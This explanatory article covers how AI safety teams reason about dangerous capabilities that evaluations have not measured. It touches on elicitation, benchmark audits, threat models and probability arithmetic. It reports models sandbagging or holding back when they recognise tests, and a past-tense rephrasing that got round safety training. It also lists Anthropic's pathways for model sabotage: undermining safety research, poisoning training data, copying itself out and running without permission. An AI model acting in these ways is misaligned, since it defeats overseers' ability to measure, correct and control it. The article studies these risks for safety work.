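# How AI safety teams reason about capabilities that no evaluation has measured

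## What it means for a capability to be unmeasured

AI developers test their models before release, partly to find abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Tests for such abilities are usually called capability evaluations. Developers use the results to decide how to train a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. But a general-purpose model has more abilities than anyone has time to test, and some of the tasks that matter most are too dangerous to use as tests. Safety teams in companies, government institutes and research groups therefore also have to reason about capabilities that no evaluation has measured. They rely on tests of related abilities, expert judgement and analysis of how a harm would come about, and developers have to act on their conclusions while these are still uncertain.

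### The basic terms

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, someone gathers vases already known to be real or forged, asks Kevin about each and checks his answers. What Kevin can do is his capability, and the test is an evaluation of it.

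The same example illustrates the other terms if Kevin works for an auction house. Whether he speaks up about a fake or keeps quiet to please the seller depends on his propensity, meaning how readily he does something he is able to do. The auction house might bar anyone who catches nine forgeries in ten from handling the stock alone, since someone that skilled could swap a real vase for a good copy. That catch rate is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Kevin will also catch more forgeries with a strong lamp, a reference book and a whole afternoon than at a glance. Providing such help is called elicitation. For an AI model, it consists of prompting, software tools, extra computation and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

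For Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They identify the model with its trained parameters and architecture, and treat everything around it (hidden instructions, connected tools, the method of picking each next word) as background conditions that a tester can change. On this view, the same model can fail under one set-up and succeed under another without its capabilities changing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it).

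Capability and propensity also differ in their mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. For capability they take a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and it never falls as capability increases. The propensity formula multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is likely only inside a band. One test item offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance or $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model picks the $500 and an overcautious one picks the $10, though both may be able to work out the averages. In experiments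 on six families of models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. The experiments covered mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so they don't show how well the method would work on dangerous behaviour. They do show that a low score can come from a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

### Why a test gives only a lower limit

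One real success proves that an AI model can do a task, but any number of failures proves only that those attempts did not work. Similarly, a person who misses a clever forgery may lack the eye for it, or may have had bad light or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but cannot, under current methods, establish upper bounds.

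Testers can miss a capability because they make too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail, giving a score of zero, is 0.98^20, or about 67%. An attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Testers can reduce this error by making more attempts. About 150 failures in a row are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 2%.

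Repetition does not help, though, if the set-up is poor. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A later project, Naptime, put different supporting software around the same model, which then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) give an older example in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step could significantly raise its performance. They use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model already has but researchers have not noticed. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what someone else could draw out of it.

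When a test fails to find a dangerous ability, the strength of that evidence depends on who else might try to find the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by people, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that current evaluations achieve this, and they think the problem is worse for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found. Their case against treating test results as upper limits on capability is strongest when a single test is the only evidence. If skilled testers fail to find an ability after months of work with tools that no attacker has, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, and inability arguments (the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require) depend on such evidence.

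Successes also need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that many models may have been trained on the test questions, and that multiple-choice formats let models reach correct answers through shortcuts. Even a success free of these problems covers only the tested task. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, but the problems in a real attack don't come from a question set.

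### Five ways a capability goes unmeasured

Sometimes a capability is unmeasured because nobody thought of it. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a model trained on genetic sequences as well as text might spot a biological threat that human experts had missed, so no expert would have written a test for that ability.

In other cases, the team knows what it wants to measure but cannot run the test because it would be too dangerous, slow or expensive. For example, a developer cannot ask a novice to build a working biological weapon to see whether a model's advice is useful.

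Testers often use a proxy instead, a safe task that resembles the real one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of AI developers, lists several common proxies. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which can show that a model knows relevant biology but not that it could help a beginner rescue a failed experiment. Harding and Sharadin give the similar example of Kevin, who is tested only on Yuan dynasty vases. His score is evidence of whether he can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two tasks are alike. A hurried reader can also mistake a proxy score for a measurement of the real task.

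A test can also stop working because models have become too good at it. Once scores bunch near the maximum, the test is saturated and no longer shows improvement. Two models that both score 97% on a biology quiz may differ greatly in what they could do in a laboratory. Saturation can happen fast. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By that September, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

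Finally, test conditions or the model's own behaviour can hide a capability. A model with safety training may refuse to answer a question about toxins, and an automatic marker may count the refusal as ignorance. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check low scores for refusals and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A newer difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 statement of research priorities, describes how Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 as an outside evaluator (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The model remarked so often on being tested that the testers did not regard their results as reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. That was a test of propensity, but a model that recognises a test could also hold back on a capability evaluation.

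More testing solves only some of the five. A harder test fixes saturation, and better elicitation recovers some hidden ability, but neither helps with a danger that nobody has imagined or a task that testers aren't allowed to set. Several of the five can apply at once. The usual example is help with biological weapons, where testers cannot set the real task and some of the proxy tests are saturated.

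### How the practice arose

The idea of testing models specifically for dangerous capabilities took shape in 2023. That May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed separate evaluations of whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running). As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own aims went wrong. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Shevlane and colleagues also listed weaknesses in their proposal, including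 unknown routes to harm and the danger of trusting the tests too much.

Developers then began to tie safeguards to test results. *ANCHOR* (2026) traces this step to two documents from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks use if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated capability. In 2025, OpenAI's framework had two such capability levels. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needed safeguards. A model at "Critical" could open up unprecedented new routes, and OpenAI was to halt its development until specified protections were in place. Developers assumed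 that tests would show whether a model had reached a given level. During 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had done so, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus described the same position for both cyber and biological misuse.

### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the "evaluation gap" as the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues trace it to three weaknesses. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Second, good benchmark results do not establish how a system will behave with real users. In one study, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving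 unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every use. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed some models' safety training. These two examples concern behaviour and safeguards more than capability, so the evaluation gap includes more than unmeasured capabilities.

Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. They tend to overstate everyday usefulness. Bengio and colleagues describe a coding agent whose programs worked but still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use them. They also cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks while the programmers believed they were working faster. For dangerous capabilities, they worry that tests will understate what a model can do. Results depend heavily on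 the examples and prompts that testers choose, so it is hard to show with high confidence that a model cannot do something, and models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A safety team therefore cannot correct the scores by raising or lowering them all by a fixed amount. It has to know how the testers got each score, which is why the Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to record the version of the system, its tools and environment, the elicitation procedure and the assumptions that connect the test to the risk.

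## Finding what the evaluations leave out

Before a safety team can reason about unmeasured capabilities, it has to identify them. The most direct way is to audit its existing tests. The team takes a list of capabilities from a law, a company policy or a published taxonomy and matches each test item to the capability it bears on. A capability with no matching items is a gap. Kevin's auction house could do the same by listing the dynasties whose vases it sells and counting how many vases from each it has shown him.

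### Matching tests to a list of capabilities

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) audited public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in this way. It took its list from the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The paper selected five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in their technical documents, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of 2,500 questions by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

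Labelling all 194,955 questions by hand was impractical, so a language model did it. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It then labelled the full set and could give a question several labels. The results for capabilities were as follows.

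| Capability named in the Code | Matching questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data (text, images, sound) | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
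| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Most of the matches were to propensities instead. More than 100,000 questions matched the tendency to hallucinate (to state false or unsupported things as fact), largely because the labeller counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

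Some of the larger numbers in the table are also too high. Of the 9,502 questions on processing several kinds of data, 6,649 are MMLU questions that contain only text but refer to something visual, such as a geometric figure. The totals for whole categories of risk have the same problem. Prandi and colleagues assign 844 questions to loss of control over AI systems, but 813 of those (all except 31) are matches to "misalignment", and most of the 813 are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

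The zeros are good evidence that these benchmarks contain very little on the three capabilities, but not that they contain nothing. The zeros could be labelling errors, since Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 76% of the capability labels that the experts had given. If the benchmarks had contained ten questions on evading oversight, and the model had a 24% chance of missing each one independently, its chance of missing all ten would be less than one in a million. But a capability that hardly appears in the benchmarks probably didn't appear in the experts' sample either, so nobody knows how well the model would have recognised it.

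### What a count misses

A count of public benchmarks misses the private tests that developers run and describe in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests and safety findings. For example, the count includes no questions on self-replication because it leaves out tests like those that ARC Evals ran on GPT-4 and Claude. It also omits some relevant public material. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks and did not include the SecureBio biology benchmark, although their own survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. Their conclusion therefore covers only public benchmarks, which they call insufficient on their own as evidence for regulators.

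A developer can apply the same method to its private tests. For each capability, it should record the score, whether the test is a proxy, whether scores on it have saturated, how often the model refused, and which tools the model had.

A count also cannot show what is missing from the list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks in an attempt to estimate this larger omission. It classifies each by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they have evidence about how it arises. It places 170 under "known knowns", risks that researchers have already verified, such as social bias. Another 33 address "known unknowns" by searching for new forms of a familiar problem, for instance by generating many variants of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Five address "unknown knowns", failures that specialists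 have documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data.

Only two of the 210 address "unknown unknowns", for which no earlier evidence exists. In one, language models wrote new tests, and in the other, several models interacted with each other. Together they revealed behaviour that nobody had specified beforehand, including herding among models and abilities that got worse as models grew larger.

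Yu and colleagues had to judge which category each benchmark belonged in, and the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Most of the benchmarks also concern harmful behaviour and the strength of safeguards, so two in 210 is weak evidence of how much effort goes into finding unknown capabilities. Designers state which risks they leave out for only 72 of the benchmarks, which matters more in practice because an auditor has to work out the omissions in the rest from the questions.

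### Searching without a list

Open-ended search, the alternative to counting, looks for capabilities that nobody has named in advance. In exploratory red-teaming, people with relevant knowledge use the model freely and try to get it to do something harmful or surprising. They can follow up on an odd answer, which a fixed test cannot do, but they are slow and tend to search within their own expertise. Yu and colleagues recommend supplementing this work with software that mutates prompts, experiments in which several models interact, and a channel for outsiders to submit findings.

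Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed most of the search to a language model. One model acts as a "scientist" and invents tasks for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of the same model. The procedure is a loop:

1. The scientist receives examples of the tasks found so far, with the subject's results, and proposes a task that is new in an interesting way.
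2. It writes the task out in full, with instructions for the subject and a method of scoring the answer. Where a program cannot mark the answer, a language model does.
3. The system compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it adds too little.
4. The subject attempts the task several times.
5. The system stores the task and the result, whether the subject succeeded or failed, and the loop starts again.

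At the end, the system groups similar tasks and summarises what the tested model can and cannot do. Lu, Hu and Clune ran the procedure on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks and revealed unexpected abilities and failures. In surveys, human judgements of the answers largely agreed with the automatic scores.

This search is much wider than a human team could manage, but the scientist model limits it. A task enters the archive only if the scientist can propose it, describe it and supply a way to score it. When the scientist and the subject are the same model, they may also share blind spots. A scientist with safety training might refuse to propose the dangerous tasks that a safety team most wants to know about. The output is therefore best treated as a set of leads. If the subject does well on an unfamiliar task, the team still has to work out whether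 that ability could contribute to harm.

Records of real use provide leads from another direction, because millions of users try things that no tester would. They also show which gaps matter most in practice. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for the model Claude 3 Haiku with data on how often people make each kind of request, using the formula

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

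The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a public collection of conversations. Multiplying the share of requests the model failed to refuse by how common each kind was gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 requests for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate. This weighting suits common harms. It would be misleading for biological weapons, because a single successful request could matter more than all the others, and past use is a poor guide to what people could do with a more capable model.

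### Exploratory tests in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes several attempts to test for dangers that the company could not specify in advance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of them. OpenAI cannot test for a line of research it has not thought of, so one of the tests, EUREKA-Bench, looks for open-ended scientific creativity, on the reasoning that it could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

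In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop and program a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology. The problems cover enzyme function, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation and the interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. Both grades are necessary because a model could score well on accuracy by applying a textbook method, or on novelty by proposing something that does not work. It is still an assumption that performance on this task indicates whether a model could notice a new way to cause harm, since inventing a better way to predict protein stability may take different abilities.

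Another test, Bio-Probe, measures how well a model predicts the results of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. The model cannot have learned the unpublished results from papers, which removes one of the main doubts about benchmark scores. But the sample is small. If each result yielded one yes-or-no prediction, a model that got 14 of the 21 right would not have done significantly better than chance. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

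An outside group, Sequitur Research, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models in the release, could carry out simulated laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check its results. The task represented several weeks of work, including operating instruments, handling samples and recovering from mistakes, and the testers gave no guidance during a run. OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for a worrying result, so even a high score had no agreed consequence.

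OpenAI also tried exploratory red-teaming. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards. It asked them to play an adversary with no specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas, and to give the model only short, open-ended prompts. They worked in a secure environment and shared the details with nobody outside the testing group, since publishing a dangerous idea could itself do harm. They judged that the model was weak at this overall and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. That is some evidence against the capability, but it comes from two people, and experts who supplied their own ideas and pushed the model harder might have got more from it. Outsiders also can't check this judgment, because the evidence for it is secret.

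The model's measured improvement varied widely between tests. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and rose a little on those for the Critical level, while Sequitur found large improvements. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. OpenAI did report more signs of test awareness than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which gives his suspicion some support. But the tests also measure different things, and a model can get better at running a long simulated experiment without getting better at answering difficult questions or thinking of new threats. The difference in results isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

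### The duty to look for unlisted risks

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to looking for risks beyond those it names. Its safety and security chapter names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To do this, they must consider what they know about the model and similar models, analyse the nature and sources of each possible risk, and decide which ones are systemic, meaning serious enough to affect the Union at large. Their model evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and capabilities.

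Developers promised much less in their own policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On identifying new kinds of risk, every company scored between 0% and 10%, where 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find them. On most other subjects, a company could improve its score considerably by copying the best of its competitors, but on this one, copying would raise its score to 10% at most.

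Some frameworks also make it hard to include a risk that hasn't been measured. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with stating their conditions for including a risk, one of which is that the risk should be measurable. A company that applied this condition literally could leave out a capability because no test for it existed, which would make the gap in testing permanent.

The scores apply to what the frameworks say, and practice may be better. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but research papers did not count towards the score. The review also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's exercise with the two pandemic experts shows that a company can do some open-ended testing without promising it. But a company can drop an unwritten practice when a release is late, and nobody outside would know.

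### Capabilities that testers could not reach

A list can show a test beside every capability and still mislead if the test came too late or the testers could not get past the safeguards. Timing matters because companies use new models for their own work. In August 2026, Anthropic was using a model known as Model 2 internally before its tests were complete. An audit at public release would miss this kind of gap if the tests were finished by then, but the risk begins with internal use. OpenAI explains, in an account of threats from GPT-6.2 quoted by thezvi, that a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results and so undermine the safety measures for later models. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as public release.

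Outside testers have little time even before a public release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, including one week with the versions closest to the final product. It received access on 26 October and the updated launch candidates on 6 November, then delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

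Safeguards can also hide a capability, because evaluators may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In June 2026, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not tell whether the model was unable to do a task or its safeguards were blocking it. An audit should record such a result as missing, not as a failure.

Two OpenAI products show how large the effect can be. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a biology model that the company offers only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), this model has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When refusals were counted as wrong answers, they scored 63.3% and 78.3% respectively. On Harding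 and Sharadin's definition, these are one model with one set of capabilities, so the 15-point difference comes from the system around the model.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. For GPT-Rosalind-6, this score is 85.0%. If the model had answered every question, its score should have been between 78.3% and 85.0%. OpenAI's guideline for High capability on this test is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, and OpenAI kept the model at High. The correction works only because each question has a right answer and the refusals are visible. It would not help with a long laboratory task that the model abandoned halfway, or with a model that deliberately gave a poor answer instead of refusing.

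A better solution is to give testers a version without the safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological requests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it provided several versions of the same underlying model: one with the filters off, one with neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards, and others with full protection. This let SecureBio test ability and safeguards separately. It found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, with no clear jump. It also found that an early version with the filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. The filters had hidden this problem in the fully protected versions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every such request.

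## Turning a harm scenario into a claim that can be tested

A safety team that finds a gap in its tests has to decide whether the gap matters. Some abilities, such as writing sonnets, don't need a test, but an untested ability to evade oversight could be serious. Teams usually decide by using a threat model, which describes who or what would cause a harm, the steps involved, and what the AI model must be able to do at each step. To guide testing, the threat model has to yield a hypothesis, which is a claim about the AI model that some possible observation would make less likely.

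### The procedure

The reasoning has five stages.

1. Name the harm and the actor. "A cyberattack" is too vague, because different attackers need different kinds of help.
2. List the steps the actor has to complete.
3. Ask what limits the actor at each step, such as knowledge, money, time or fear of arrest.
4. State the capability that would remove the limit, including how reliably the model must succeed and with what tools.
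5. Choose an observation that would count against the hypothesis, and write it down before running the test.

Consider a company that sells appointment software to small medical clinics and wants to know how quickly they must install its security updates. An update repairs a flaw, but it also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, so a clinic that installs it late is at risk. (The figures in this example are only illustrative.)

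The harm is that clinics lose their appointment records for several days because a criminal group has locked their systems and demanded payment. The actor is a small group with no expert on software flaws. A national intelligence service would be the wrong choice of actor because it already employs such experts, so a model would add little.

The group has to notice the update, identify the flaw it repairs, write a program that exploits the flaw, find clinics that have not installed the update, and break in and collect the money. Noticing an update takes no effort, and the group already knows how to find victims and collect money from its other crimes. The obstacles are identifying the flaw and writing the program, which would take an expert about two weeks.

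The hypothesis is therefore that the model, given a new update and ordinary programming tools, can write a working attack program within a day for at least one update in ten. If so, clinics that wait two weeks to install updates are at risk for most of that time, even from a group with no expert.

To test this, the company picks 30 updates that came out after the model's training data ended, and an expert confirms that the flaw each one fixes can be exploited. Testers then run a version of the model without safeguards on all 30, inside a sealed network. They agree beforehand that 30 failures will count against the hypothesis. If the model's true success rate were one in ten, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

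How much 30 failed attempts should change the company's mind depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the company starts out 30% confident that the model has the capability. If a capable model has a 4% chance of failing all 30 times and a model without the capability always fails, 30 failures should reduce that confidence to about 2%. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the testers' set-up hid the capability, perhaps because they supplied the wrong tools. A capable model would then have about a 33% chance of failing every time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04), and the same result should reduce the company's confidence only to about 12%.

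The company could also be wrong about what limits the group. If court records showed that such groups already have more attack programs than they have time to use, a model that wrote more of them would make little difference to the clinics, even if it scored well. A low score rules out only one route, since the group might still get in by guessing passwords.

### Forms of scenario

A threat model like this one suits a harm whose steps people already understand. Safety researchers use several other kinds of scenario to answer different questions.

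In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) turns the capability from stage four into a tripwire, a capability that triggers an if-then commitment to apply safeguards. One of his examples is the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He looks for capabilities with a plausible threat model and very high potential damage, where the necessary safeguards are hard to build, since easy safeguards don't need a commitment in advance. A tripwire should also help people design tests so demanding that a model that fails them is unlikely to have the capability.

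Tripwires let a company decide how it will respond before a release is due and commercial pressure peaks. But a tripwire keeps the assumptions of the scenario it came from. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi reads the new wording as covering only models that substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts that as the main scenario but worries that a model could help in some other way without crossing the threshold.

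In a tabletop exercise, people play company executives, officials or attackers and respond to events that an organiser announces. The software company could run one in which an attack begins on a Saturday. It might discover that nobody on duty has the authority to switch off a clinic's system, or that it has no phone numbers for half its customers. An exercise is good at finding such problems in the response, but it provides no evidence about what a model can do, because the organiser decides that in advance.

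A narrative forecast tells a longer story, with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. *AI 2027*, which is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, and branches into two endings. Writing a story forces forecasters to make their assumptions about computing power, security and politics fit together, and the dates let readers compare it with later events. But a story needs many details that have little to do with the main claim. If one of them turns out wrong, readers may not be able to tell whether the main claim has failed too.

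Another form starts from the conclusion a developer would like to reach. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic imagined a future model able to sabotage its developer's work and outlined the evidence that might still justify using it. (ASL-4 was a level in the company's safety policy.) One sketch relied on examining the model's internals, another on monitoring and restrictions that would hold even if the model tried to defeat them, and a third on showing that training had not rewarded dangerous behaviour. Such a sketch shows researchers what evidence they would still need.

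Applying this approach to a real model proved harder. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The usual division of a safety argument into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models. Real deployments also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. A team that writes a scenario should therefore check it early with the people who run the systems it describes.

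### Why multiplying the steps misleads

Multiplying the chances of each step in a scenario gives a reliable estimate for the whole only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step makes success at the next no more likely. For AI models this is often false, because the same skill can help with several steps. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of managing each of five steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that it manages all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. But if all five depend on a single skill, and 0.3 is the chance that the model has it, then the chance of completing every step is close to 0.3, which is more than 120 times as high.

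Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the model has the skill. The model completes each step 95% of the time if it has the skill and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Its chance of completing any single step is still about 0.3, but its chance of completing all five is about 0.3 × 0.95^5, or 0.23.

The correct rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

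The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that the model manages the fifth step given that it has managed the other four. That is usually much higher than the chance someone would estimate for the fifth step alone.

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was wrong. But the calculation was faulty, because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown some of the popularity he needs for the later ones.

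The product also covers only one attempt by one route. If each attempt has a 0.0024 chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a better than even chance of producing at least one. Anyone who wants to make a scenario look unlikely can keep splitting its steps until the product is almost zero.

These dependencies should also affect what a team tests. If every step depends on the same skill, the team can learn nearly as much from a good test of that skill as from a test of the whole chain, with far less work. If the steps need unrelated skills, the team should test the one the model is most likely to lack.

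### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's Risk Report for August 2026 applies scenario reasoning on a large scale to the company's own models, mainly Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. One of its threat models is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with extensive access inside an organisation uses that access to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later serious harm more likely.

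Anthropic divides the threat into eight pathways:

1. The model makes less than its full effort across safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company's control and operates on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company's systems without permission.
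7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) listed nine representative pathways. Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined each pathway individually. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called the same area "sabotage" and discussed "other pathways" separately.

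In the August edition, Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts:

total risk = covered pathways + uncovered pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two terms concern unintended misalignment. In Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that pathways beyond the eight it lists add little risk, because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and the eight cover the possibilities it could identify. In Claim 8, it argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because planting a dangerous tendency undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive to do it.

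That leaves the covered pathways, which Anthropic divides by the kind of misalignment. It calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it exists. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in narrower conditions and could escape notice. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

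The claims fill in these terms with words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat likely |
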